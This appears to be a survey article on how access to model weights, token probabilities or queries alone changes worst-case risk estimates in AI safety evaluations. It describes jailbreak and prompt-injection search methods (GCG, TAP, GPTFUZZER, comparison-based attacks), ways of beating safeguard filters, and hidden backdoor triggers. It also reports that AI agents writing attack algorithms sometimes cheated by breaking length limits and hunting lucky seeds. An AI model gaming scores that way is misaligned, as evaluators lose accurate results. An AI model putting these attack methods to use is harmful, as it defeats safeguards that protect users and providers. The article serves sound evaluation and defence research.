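# How much access to model weights changes worst-case risk estimates in AI safety evaluations

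## What a worst-case estimate claims, and whose access it assumes

Developers of large language models and outside evaluators run safety evaluations to find out how much harm a malicious user could do with a model. Some tests measure whether the model can do harmful tasks, such as turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Others measure how reliably it refuses to help malicious users. The most important result for a release decision is the worst harm a determined attacker could do, which depends on the attacker's access to the model. An attacker might only be able to type questions into a website, or might be able to download the whole model and change it.

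Evaluators' access can also be limited, and it may differ from the attacker's. An outside team that can only query a model will tend to underestimate the risk from people who will have its weights. A developer that tests its model in-house without filters will tend to overestimate the risk from customers who can only use it with filters.

### Weights, safeguards and levels of access

A language model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and a short program that uses them to turn text into more text. Training sets the weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model on their own machines, read the intermediate values it computes (its activations) and change the weights. They can also compute gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would shift if any one number in the model or its input changed slightly. Developers need gradients for training, but an attacker can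 use them to guess which change to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely.

Most developers put their models through refusal training, a late stage of training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. This training changes the weights, so its effect is included in any copy of them. A company that runs its model as a service can add protections outside the weights. It can screen requests and answers with classifiers (separate models that flag misuse), keep records of the traffic, and close the accounts of customers who look dangerous. The company's classifiers and account closures don't apply to someone running their own copy of the weights. The term "safeguards" covers all of these protections, including refusal training, and a "jailbreak" is a prompt or method that gets past them.

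*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, and most of the literature uses some version of this scheme. Query access, or black-box access, means sending inputs and reading outputs, as a person does when typing into a chatbot. A student has weight access, or white-box access, after copying an open-weight model (one that anyone may download) onto a university's computers. Intermediate access, or grey-box access, lies between the two. A programmer has it if the service returns the probability of each candidate word along with the text. A customer of a fine-tuning service has it too. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains the model a little further on them and keeps the altered copy on its own machines.

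Papers differ on where grey-box access, the middle level, begins and ends. Charnock and colleagues count the ability to fine-tune as white-box access, although a customer who fine-tunes a model never sees its weights. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on twelve published defences, classes an attacker who sees output probabilities as black-box. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture, but not the parameter values. A claim that a model withstands "grey-box" attack therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker could do.

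### The worst case as a maximum

Security researchers call such a list, together with what the attacker wants and knows, a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide for researchers who defend machine-learning systems against deliberately misleading inputs, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out that a robustness claim without a threat model is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A threat model should also include limits on the attacker's resources. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* names caps on queries, computing power and time, each of which reduces the range of attacks the evaluator has to consider.

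Write $S$ for the system, $A$ for the set of all courses of action open to an attacker with the stated access and resources, and $H(S,a)$ for the harm that results from the course of action $a$. The worst case is

$$W(S,A)=\max_{a\in A} H(S,a).$$

A course of action can be a single prompt, a month of conversations under several accounts, or a fine-tuning run followed by a prompt.

Nobody has a good unit for harm, so evaluators count something else, such as working exploits or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets the behaviour it seeks. It then makes a difference whether one averages first or maximises first. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss of an image classifier $f$ as

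$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image with correct label $y$, $x'$ is an altered version within a distance $\epsilon$ of it, and $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The attacker picks the best alteration for each image separately, and the average comes afterwards. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences at the level of prompts ("SoK" stands for systematisation of knowledge), takes the success rate of each attack over all requests and reports the highest. Suppose two attacks each succeed on a different half of the requests. The survey's measure gives 50%, while a maximum taken request by request gives 100%. For an attacker who can simply try the other method when one fails, 100% is the right answer.

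Ordinary testing estimates average behavior and can miss the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure, but someone who deliberately looks for one may find it quickly.

Wider access adds members to $A$ and removes none. The holder of the weights can send the model any prompt that a chatbot user can send, and can do other things besides. So $A_{\text{query}}\subseteq A_{\text{intermediate}}\subseteq A_{\text{weights}}$, and since a maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller,

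$$W(S,A_{\text{query}})\le W(S,A_{\text{intermediate}})\le W(S,A_{\text{weights}}).$$

A company's service may connect the model to web search or run it on hardware that a downloader could not afford, so a person with only the model's weights may lack some of the customer's options. Someone who has the weights and can also use the service has at least as many options as the customer.

No evaluator can compute $W$. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. An evaluation tries some finite collection $T$ of the courses of action in $A$ and reports the worst result it saw:

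$$\widehat{W}=\max_{a\in T}H(S,a)\le W(S,A).$$

A worst-case estimate based on attacks is a lower bound on the risk. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten et al., 2025) describes the standard approach, in which attacks raise the lower bound, mathematical certificates of robustness reduce the upper bound, and the true value lies between them. For language models, the upper bound is mostly missing. Certification was already difficult for large image datasets, and the size of language models and the openness of natural language make it harder. An evaluator who reports that no attack succeeded has therefore given a lower bound on the risk but no upper bound.

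$\widehat{W}$ is a reliable lower bound only if attacks are scored accurately. If a grader marks a vague or wrong answer as a successful attack, $\widehat{W}$ can exceed the true value. Schwinn and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which language models acting as judges were often only slightly better than chance, and Nasr and colleagues verified their successful attacks by hand for this reason.

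The measured maximum can fall when access grows, even though the true one cannot, because two searches rarely try the same things. In work on image classifiers, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats this as a warning sign. A query-only attacker's options are a strict subset of those of an attacker with the weights, so if query-only attacks do better, the defence is probably giving the other attacker misleading gradients. With language models, the same thing can happen without a defence that misleads the attacker. Text is discrete, so the small numerical change a gradient suggests does not correspond to a different word, and the search becomes a huge combinatorial problem. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks still did worse than human jailbreakers and usually fell well short of complete success even on undefended models. In October 2025 Nasr and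 colleagues still called gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommended methods that work on the text directly. Against one defence, a specially optimised protective prompt, their gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time and a reinforcement-learning attack that needed no gradients succeeded 98% of the time. The gap is small and could be noise, but it favours the attack that needs less access.

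An evaluator with more access can easily keep the measured figure from falling as access increases by including every weaker attacker's attempts and taking the maximum over all attempts. These should include the original requests, unmodified. In the tests in *SoK* (2025), the open-weight model Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55.2% of harmful requests in their original wording, but to only 24.8% on average after attacks had rewritten them, apparently because the rewriting garbled many of the requests. The 24.8% therefore underestimates what an attacker could get, since the original requests succeeded more often.

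### Three things that weight access does

Having the weights may help an evaluator search for prompts, allow actions that no prompt can replace, and expose behaviour that the model has not shown. Reports often group all three under "white-box testing", but they affect the worst case differently, and only the new actions raise it.

Suppose an evaluator searching for prompts uses gradients to find an odd string of characters that makes a closed model answer a question it should refuse. A chatbot user could already have typed that string, since doing so requires no access to the weights. Finding it therefore leaves $W$ for that user unchanged but moves the evaluator's lower bound closer to it.

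If a threat model limits how much an attacker can search, as well as what the attacker can do with the result, then gradients do increase what is within reach, because a chatbot user might never have found the string without them. Threat models usually leave out the limit on searching for two reasons. First, strings are easy to copy, so one person who can find a good one can supply everybody else. Second, Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to measure the strength of the defence, not the effect of the attacker's limited resources. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

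Access to the weights also adds new actions. A person can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, alter its activations while it runs, or run it without a classifier monitoring it. Che and colleagues call changes to weights and activations "model tampering". A user can't do any of these three things by prompting the original model, so $A$ grows and $W$ can rise with it. The rise may be large if refusal training was all that kept users from a dangerous ability, but fine-tuning on a few examples is unlikely to create an ability the model never had.

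An evaluation labelled "white-box" may not have tested an attacker who changes the weights, which is the main case for an open-weight language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak attacks, give their white-box attacker full access to parameters and gradients but rule out fine-tuning. That is sensible because they want to study weaknesses in the model's own behaviour, but it means their white-box figures can only reflect a better search for jailbreaks. In earlier work on image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues likewise mention an attacker who flips bits in the network's weights but put that attacker outside the scope of the defences they discuss.

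Hidden behaviour is the hardest of the three to measure. A model may behave well on nearly every input an evaluator sends but badly on some rare kind of input, which researchers call a trigger. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that if an input drawn from the test distribution sets off the behaviour with probability $\varepsilon$, seeing it at least once with probability $1-\eta$ takes at least $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ queries. For a trigger that appears once in a million test inputs, 95% confidence requires about three million queries.

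Missing the trigger makes the risk estimate wrong by an amount that Srivastava also bounds. Let $\delta$ be the trigger's frequency in real use and $L$ the difference in average loss between inputs that set it off and inputs that do not, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator who draws $m$ random test inputs must, in the worst case, expect an error of at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

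If each test input has the same one-in-a-million chance of setting off the trigger, but half of real inputs set it off, then with 100,000 test inputs and $L=1$ the error is at least 0.11, which is large on a scale that ends at 1.

Real evaluators do not draw questions at random, though. If an evaluator chooses each query based on earlier replies, the guarantee is only $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, which is far weaker and in this example comes to less than one millionth. Srivastava recovers a strong result for such evaluators only by assuming a cryptographic trigger that nobody can find in feasible time without the key. The theorem therefore gives much more reason for alarm about deliberately planted triggers than about accidental ones.

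On the other side of the comparison, an evaluator who can read the model's internals needs a number of samples that does not depend on $\varepsilon$ at all. It is enough to have

$$m\ge\frac{18}{\gamma^2\varepsilon_R^2}\ln\frac{12}{\eta},$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the error one will tolerate, $\eta$ is now the chance of exceeding it, and $\gamma$ (at most 1) grades how well a probe of the internals detects the triggered state. For a fairly good probe with $\gamma=0.8$, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, about 62,000 samples suffice. Weight access should not get all the credit for this. Srivastava's white-box evaluator may also sample inputs from real deployment, where the trigger is common, and the query-only evaluators may not. The result also takes a working probe for granted, and finding one is much of the difficulty in practice.

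None of this changes $W$. A trigger is an input, and whoever knows it can type it in.

### Setting the evaluator beside the attacker

An evaluator's access and an attacker's access are separate choices, and whether a worst-case estimate is too high or too low depends on both. In the table, "matched" means only that the evaluator could have tried anything the attacker could. The evaluator may still have missed the worst case, so even a matched estimate tends to be too low.

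| Attacker | Evaluator queries the released service | Evaluator also fine-tunes through a service | Evaluator holds the weights and tests with no filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public user of a closed service | Matched | Too high, if results from fine-tuned copies count | Too high |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Too low | Matched | Too high, where the service screens training data and answers |
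| Thief of the weights | Too low | Too low | Matched |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | Too low | Too low | Matched at release, too low as methods improve |

The thief and the downloader have the same technical powers and differ mainly in numbers and time. A theft probably gives the weights to one well-equipped group, while an open release gives them to everyone permanently, and people can pass on their altered versions. Evaluators have far less time. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside teams, Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. An estimate can therefore match the downloader's access perfectly and still reflect only a few days' work, when other people will have years to work on the weights.

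Evaluators with the weights can avoid the "too high" cells by reporting only what prompts achieved and by putting the filters back if the developer supplies them. Evaluators with only query access cannot avoid the "too low" cells, because they cannot fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues expect fuller access to reduce exaggerated findings as well as missed ones, because evaluators with more time and resources can rerun tests and have more context for designing them.

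### Why the bare model can overstate a closed system's risk

A company's product is the model plus the systems around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how much those systems can matter, because the two products have identical weights. Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users with some of its filters relaxed, while Fable 5.1 is for the general public. A probe monitors the model's activations on all of Fable's traffic and flags what looks related to hacking, and a second model then determines whether to block it. When a request is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces.

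In one test in the card, the model got crashes in 50 categories from an old version of the Firefox browser and had to build a working exploit from them, with five attempts per category. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no figure for Fable 5.1. Its filters fired consistently on all the hacking evaluations, so that its performance was "nearly identical" to that of Opus 4.8, and the company concluded that Fable adds nothing to an attacker's hacking ability beyond what Opus 4.8 already offers. An evaluator who had only the bare model would have reported 98% and, if asked about the public product, would have been describing something the public cannot buy. (The test also leaves out the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so 98% is not a rate of break-ins to real computers either.)

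The filtered figure has its own weakness, because the testers did not disguise their requests. When Anthropic launched the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it likewise reported that the filters kept the model from making any progress on its hacking tests, and added that these runs did not involve attempts to evade the safeguards. A worst-case estimate has to include such attempts. For a member of the public, the worst case therefore lies somewhere between the filtered and unfiltered results, depending on how well the filters withstand deliberate evasion.

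The evidence on that is fairly good for the filters, but it all comes from unsuccessful searches, so it gives only a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. In a bug bounty, which pays people to report flaws, outside hackers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across most questions in a field. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes over 1,700 hours of attacks on an improved filter. No attack got answers to all eight target questions in the detail that an unfiltered model would give.

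Universal jailbreaks get this attention because serious misuse takes many questions. Anthropic argued in May 2025 that the attackers it worries about would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards have a 5% chance of catching each harmful query, independently of the others, and that one catch closes the account. Someone who needs 40 answers then gets them all only about 13% of the time ($0.95^{40}\approx 0.13$), even though each query has a 95% chance of success. A test of the bare model doesn't measure this effect, because all 40 queries go through. A universal jailbreak removes most of this protection because the queries are no longer independent, and a method that gets past the safeguards once will probably do so again.

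If someone stole the weights, the filters would no longer apply, and the relevant figure would be the one measured without them. That figure might be too low, because switching off the filters leaves refusal training in place, and a thief could try to train the refusals out. According to the September card, Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. For some tests Anthropic uses a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks the refusals. Evaluators can learn a good deal about what a thief could do by querying such a version, without holding its weights.

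## Searching for harmful prompts with and without gradients

Any user can type a working prompt, so access to the weights matters in a prompt search only if it helps an evaluator find more working prompts. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, it mostly helped less than one would expect. The most successful searches tended to use the model's text replies or its token probabilities, and methods that used gradients often did much worse. However, there is evidence that the gradient methods in those experiments were poor ones.

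### How a gradient guides the search

The standard gradient-based attack is greedy coordinate gradient search, or GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It adds a short run of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request and changes them one at a time until the model complies. "Complies" is hard to optimise directly, so the attacker chooses a target reply, usually the opening words of a compliant answer, and measures how likely the model is to produce exactly those words. In the notation of *Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote attack algorithms, slightly simplified, the loss is

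$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log p(t_i\mid q,x,t_{<i}),$$

where $q$ is the request and the text around it, $x$ is the suffix, and $t_1,\dots,t_m$ are the tokens of the target reply. The loss is zero when the model is certain to give the target reply and grows as that reply becomes less likely. If the model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 1.05 and the whole reply has a 35% chance of appearing.

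A suffix of 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, allows about two million single-token swaps, and testing them all would take two million runs of the model. The gradient replaces most of those runs with an estimate. GCG represents each token as a long list of zeros with a single 1 marking which token it is. The loss changes smoothly with the numbers in that list, even though most settings of them correspond to no real text. One backward pass through the network gives $g_{j,v}$, the slope of the loss with respect to the entry for token $v$ at position $j$. The estimated effect of replacing the current token $x_j$ with $v$ is then

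$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx g_{j,v}-g_{j,x_j},$$

so a single pass ranks all two million swaps.

The ranking is rough because a slope describes very small changes and a swap is a large one. GCG uses the ranking only to draw up a shortlist. It then runs the model on a few hundred of the promising swaps, keeps the one with the lowest loss (the greedy choice) and repeats the process from there. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG usually takes 500 steps, with 512 candidates at each step. That makes 256,000 candidates for one 20-token suffix.

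GCG needs gradients from the weights to draw up the shortlist, but it needs only the loss to choose from it. The loss is computed from token probabilities, so an attacker who could see those probabilities but not the gradients could still choose from a random shortlist in the same way.

Even with the weights, GCG can fail in several ways. It considers one token swap at a time, so it can get stuck when no single swap helps but two together would. A low loss also doesn't guarantee a harmful result. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tried to make an AI agent carry out an action, such as sending an email. GCG worked better when the target was a sentence promising the action than when it was the exact command, but a model can promise an action and then not take it. Finally, GCG chooses tokens, but a user sends characters,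 which the service may split into different tokens. Hofer and colleagues discarded every candidate that changed when they converted it to text and back.

### Searches that need only replies

An attacker with query access can use another language model to search for harmful prompts. In PAIR, the attacker's model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. The title of the paper that introduced PAIR gives the number of queries as twenty. TAP, or Tree of Attacks with Pruning, extends PAIR by exploring several branches of revisions at once. A third model scores the replies, and the search drops the weakest branches. Both methods produce prompts in ordinary sentences, typically a cover story or a false claim of authority, while GCG's suffixes look like random text.

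With the settings that Hofer and colleagues used, TAP can try roughly a hundred candidates in a run, while GCG tries 204,800. Each TAP candidate takes far more computation, because a large model has to write it and another has to judge the result. Even so, a TAP run against a single task took about 0.6 hours on one high-end graphics processor, and a GCG run took about 1.5 hours.

GPTFUZZER needs only query access, but it starts from complete jailbreak prompts that people have already written. It then uses a language model to vary them. Human testers can also search without an algorithm, by reading the replies and trying different prompts.

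Random search on token probabilities needs more access than these methods but less than GCG. The attacker changes some tokens at random and keeps the change if the target reply becomes more likely.

Of the 34 attack methods that Xu and colleagues list in their *SoK*, 25 need only queries, six need the weights, and three combine queries with a surrogate model whose weights the attacker has. The list undercounts gradient methods, since *Claudini* collects more than 30 related to GCG, most of them variations on the same idea. But an evaluator with only query access still has many attacks to choose from.

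### The same requests on five open models

*SoK*, a survey of prompt-level attacks by Hong, Wu and colleagues, includes one of the better-controlled comparisons. They sent 100 harmful requests to five open-weight models, both as written and as rewritten by each of 20 attacks, and used the same automated judge to score all the answers. Sixteen of the attacks need only queries, while the other four need a copy of the model on the attacker's own machine. The table gives the highest success rate of any attack in each group.

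| Model | Requests as written | Best of 16 query-only attacks | Best of 4 attacks needing local access | Rise in the maximum from adding the 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 71% | 81.1% | 10.1 points |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 52% | 85% | 96% | 11 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 90% | 98% | 8 points |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 80% | 81% | 1 point |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 97% | 78% | 0 points |

GPTFUZZER was the strongest query-only attack on all five models. Adding the four local attacks raised the worst-case estimate by an average of 6 percentage points, a small increase given that most estimates were already above 80%.

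Gradients don't seem to account for any of that rise. The strongest local attack on the first four models was IFSJ, which puts examples of answered harmful requests into the prompt and searches for a combination that works. Hong and colleagues list it as needing logits, the raw scores from which a model computes its token probabilities. The strongest on Qwen3-8B was AutoDAN, which they ran in a version that breeds and mutates prompts with a genetic algorithm. They label only the other two attacks, GCG and COLD, as using gradients. COLD averaged 27.8% over the five models with a standard deviation of 7.8 points, so it cannot have exceeded 44% on any of them. GCG averaged 8.2% and cannot have exceeded 23%. The lowest query-only maximum in the table is 71%, so removing both gradient attacks would leave every figure in the table unchanged.

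GCG did much worse than no attack, as the same models answered 36% of the requests as written. Its suffixes mostly turned harmful answers into harmless ones. The most likely explanation is a weak setup. Hong and colleagues ran GCG for the usual 500 steps but with a "batch size" of 1. If that setting means the number of candidates per step, the search tried one candidate at each step instead of the usual 512. Their logs show an average of 16.4 queries per request for GCG, which also suggests a small search, although each attack's code counts queries differently. The 8.2% is therefore very weak evidence of what someone with the weights of these models could do.

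The comparison has other weaknesses, which don't all favour the same side. With 100 requests, a success rate near 90% has a standard error of about 3 points. When Hong and colleagues ran GPTFUZZER three more times on Llama-3.1-8B, it succeeded on every request each time, eliminating the local attacks' 8-point lead on that model. But the query-only group had sixteen chances to produce a high score, while the local group had four. The query-only group's result also depended heavily on GPTFUZZER. The next-best query-only attack averaged 56.4% over the five models, below IFSJ at 72.2% and AutoDAN at 60.9%. An evaluator who left out GPTFUZZER would probably have concluded that local access mattered a great deal.

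The scoring method could matter more than the kind of attack. Hong and colleagues had a second judge grade the same saved answers twice, all from a query-only attack called ABJ. The judge marked 94% of them as harmful when given the attack prompt beside each answer, but only 10% when given the original request instead. The table relies on a different judge, which is given only the answer, and nobody has yet checked that judge against human graders. A 10-point gap between two kinds of attack is small compared with a possible grading error of 84 points.

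### When the query-only search wins

Hofer and colleagues found a larger gap, and the attack with less access did better. They studied prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that someone else's AI agent will read. They tested agents in AgentDojo, a simulated office with email, bank accounts and travel bookings, using 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the planted instruction. On the open-weight model Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1% when each had to find wording that would work across many tasks. When each could tailor its attack to a single task, TAP succeeded in 44.6% of attempts and GCG in 23.0%.

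These rates measure prompt injection, not jailbreaking. An injected instruction doesn't have to ask for anything a model has been trained to refuse, and the attacker controls only part of what the agent reads. GCG also had a reasonable budget this time, with 800 steps of 256 candidates.

Hofer and colleagues then tested how much the gradient helps. On two of the four groups of tasks, they ran the GCG algorithm with random token swaps in place of its gradient-based shortlist. The random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the gradient version in about 25%. The difference may be noise, but the random version should have been clearly worse if the gradient helped much. They suggest that the loss changes so sharply from one token to the next that its local slope is a poor guide. They also cite Nurlanov and colleagues (2026), whose local search without gradients matched gradient-based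 jailbreaking.

TAP's lead depended on the model that wrote the prompts. With GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP's general-purpose injections succeeded 45.2% of the time. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, they succeeded only 10.7% of the time, less than half of GCG's rate, though injections tailored to one task still succeeded 36.6% of the time. Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with ABJ, which also uses a helper model. Its success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27% to 61% depending on the helper, and an attacker who could try all four helpers on each request would have reached 88%. One reason is that some helpers may refuse to write attacks. Vicuna-13B, an old chat model with little refusal training, never refused and had the highest success rate.

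"Query access" describes only what the attacker can do with the target model. An attacker with query access and a capable helper model that doesn't refuse may find more harmful prompts than one with the target's weights and standard GCG. An evaluation report that gives the access level but not the helper model omits a factor that can change the result fourfold.

An attacker with the weights can also run TAP, so having them is not a disadvantage. When a query-only attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradient search was weak, whether because of a small budget, a badly chosen target reply or a poor algorithm. For Qwen3-4B, the estimate for an attacker with the weights should therefore be at least TAP's 45.2%, and 24.1% is not a useful worst-case figure. The true value is probably higher, because GCG matched or slightly outperformed TAP on the office tasks involving email and files, which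 suggests that the two attacks succeed on partly different cases.

The local attacks' results also apply to people who can only query the model. IFSJ finds a prompt that they could submit too, so its 98% result on Llama-3.1-8B holds for them unless the service removes some of the prompt's characters.

Before believing a low success rate from a gradient search, an evaluator can run some easy checks. The evaluator can compare it with the success rate of the unaltered requests, which would have immediately shown that the GCG result on the five open models was unreliable, or replace the gradient with random choices, as Hofer and colleagues did. It also helps to restart the search several times instead of running it once for longer. Against GPT-5, whose weights nobody outside OpenAI has, general-purpose TAP injections succeeded in only 4.7% of attempts. But they worked at least once in four tries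 on 30% of the task combinations, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker willing to keep trying.

### What token probabilities add

If random swaps do about as well as gradient-guided ones, much of what GCG gets from the weights is the loss, which can be computed from token probabilities alone. A service that returns these probabilities lets the attacker measure the effect of every small change to the prompt, whereas a text refusal looks the same whether the prompt was close to working or hopeless. Xu and colleagues similarly explain that attacks that use token probabilities are so common because the detailed feedback reduces wasted attempts.

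Some providers, including Anthropic for its Claude models, do not give customers probabilities. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, found that an attacker can instead ask the target model to compare inputs. Shown two versions of an input, models could usually tell which was closer to producing a given response. The attack makes a random change, asks the model to compare the old and new versions, keeps the better one and repeats. Asking for a score did not work, because the answers were too coarse to guide a search. When asked how confident it was about the contents of an image, an open-weight model almost always answered 0, 5 or 95.

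Zhang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues that uses token probabilities. They started both attacks from the same hand-written templates, used 50 harmful requests, and allowed their own method up to 200 queries per request.

| Model | Template alone | Search on token probabilities | Search on text replies alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% |
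| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

Three of the four direct comparisons are ties at 100%, so they show that text was enough but not which signal is better. The result for GPT-4.1 mini looks like another case where the attack with more access used a weak search. Zhang and colleagues suspect that pushing the model towards a compliant opening triggered its defences, while a question about which of two prompts was more likely to work looked harmless. An attacker with access to the probabilities could also have asked that question.

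The gap between the two methods was smaller in their prompt-injection tests. On GPT-4o, the search using token probabilities succeeded in 76.8% of cases and the search using only text in 75.0%, a difference of one case out of 56. On GPT-4o mini, the rates were 85.7% and 87.5%. On two Claude models, where only the text method was possible, it raised success from under 30% to 55.4% and 62.5%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well be harder to attack. But on this evidence, hiding token probabilities protects a model only slightly from a determined attacker.

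The text-only search may also become more effective as models improve. In tests of making models misread images, it fooled the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 21.0% of the time and the 72-billion version 47.4%. The search needs a model that is fairly capable, because it relies on the model making useful comparisons between two images. The smallest version, with 3 billion parameters, was nearly immune because it always chose the first image, whichever order they came in.

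Unlike a search on local weights, this search works only if the target model will compare jailbreak prompts. GPT-4o mini consistently refused, so the search had no comparisons to use. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could train other models to refuse too, and that providers could watch for customers who send long series of nearly identical queries. A provider might notice the 79 queries that the search needed on average against Claude Sonnet 4, but an attacker running a model on their own computer can make 256,000 attempts without anyone knowing.

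### Stronger searches against twelve defences

The comparisons so far mostly used off-the-shelf attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead tested attackers who adapt their search to the defence and devote substantial resources to it. For each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, they chose the kind of search they thought most likely to work. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Meta-SecAlign, a method of training models against prompt injection, had let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks on AgentDojo. A search without gradients, in which a language model suggested changes to promising prompts, succeeded against it 96% of the time.

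Nearly all the headline results came from such searches or from reinforcement learning, in which the attacker trains its own model to write better prompts. Nasr and colleagues have a low opinion of gradient-based attacks on language models, which deserves some weight because some of them spent years using gradients to break defences for image classifiers. But they did not run every kind of search on every defence, so their opinion isn't based on a controlled comparison.

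Some successful attackers had access to more than text, though far less than the weights. Against filters that screen for injected instructions, the search received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Its success rate was above 90% against three of the four filters and 71% against the fourth. A customer who sees only whether a message got through may succeed less often.

Knowing how a defence works can help too. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden task and compares the actions it takes. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% with full knowledge of the design. This 19-point gain from documentation alone is larger than any gain from local access in the five-model comparison. Evaluators searching for harmful prompts might therefore learn more by asking the developer for a description of the safeguards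 than by asking for gradients.

Human testers still found working prompts where the algorithms failed. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, who had limited information about the systems and limited feedback from them. On a subset of cases that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all. Comparing hundreds of people with one program is uneven, but for a worst-case estimate it is enough that one person finds a working prompt.

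### How much the optimiser matters

The case against using gradients is based on particular algorithms, and these have improved. In *Claudini*, AI agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 had 33 existing attacks, their results and a program that scored new attacks under a fixed limit on computation. An agent would write a new algorithm, run it, study the result and try again, for around a hundred rounds. Each algorithm was an optimiser that used gradients from the target model to search for attack prompts, rather than a prompt written by the agent itself.

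The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if it got a harmful request labelled safe. On 40 requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time, and the best algorithms from two independent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. Each of those two was the best-scoring of a hundred versions, so their success rates are probably slightly too high, but a gain of about 30 points is too large to be explained by this selection alone.

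The second target was Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained against prompt injection with a method that Nasr and colleagues had already defeated. The best existing attack method reached 82% after automatic tuning of its settings, and the best agent-written ones reached 100%. The agents had developed these algorithms on other models, using random strings of tokens as target replies, so the algorithms were not just exploiting a quirk of Meta-SecAlign. However, the task was easier than AgentDojo's because the attacker only had to make the model print one fixed word.

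Most of the new algorithms combined parts of old ones and adjusted their settings. The few ideas that seemed new were mostly ways to get a stuck search moving again, and GCG tends to get stuck when making one swap at a time. Access to earlier work mattered a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 reduced its loss on the practice task to 0.12 with the full library, but only to 2.12 when it started from GCG alone, even with internet access. The agents also cheated occasionally. One began to exceed the suffix length limit and search for lucky random seeds, which lowered the practice loss but did not help on unseen targets.

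These gains make the value of weight access hard to measure. On the safeguard model, a better algorithm with the same access and the same amount of computation added about 30 points. In the five-model comparison, moving from query-only attacks to local ones added 6. The two numbers come from different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a gap measured with the gradient methods of 2023 may reflect the limits of those methods more than the value of gradients. An evaluator who tested an open-weight model with GCG in 2024 and found little should expect a worse result from a newer optimiser on the same weights.

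*Claudini* did not run query-only attacks like TAP on its targets, so it does not show that gradient-based attacks outperform them. On Meta-SecAlign, a search without gradients had already reached 96% on the harder task. The agents' method also does not require gradients. It needs a library of attacks, a score and a budget, so an evaluator with only query access could use it to improve TAP or GPTFUZZER.

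## Trying strings optimised on another model

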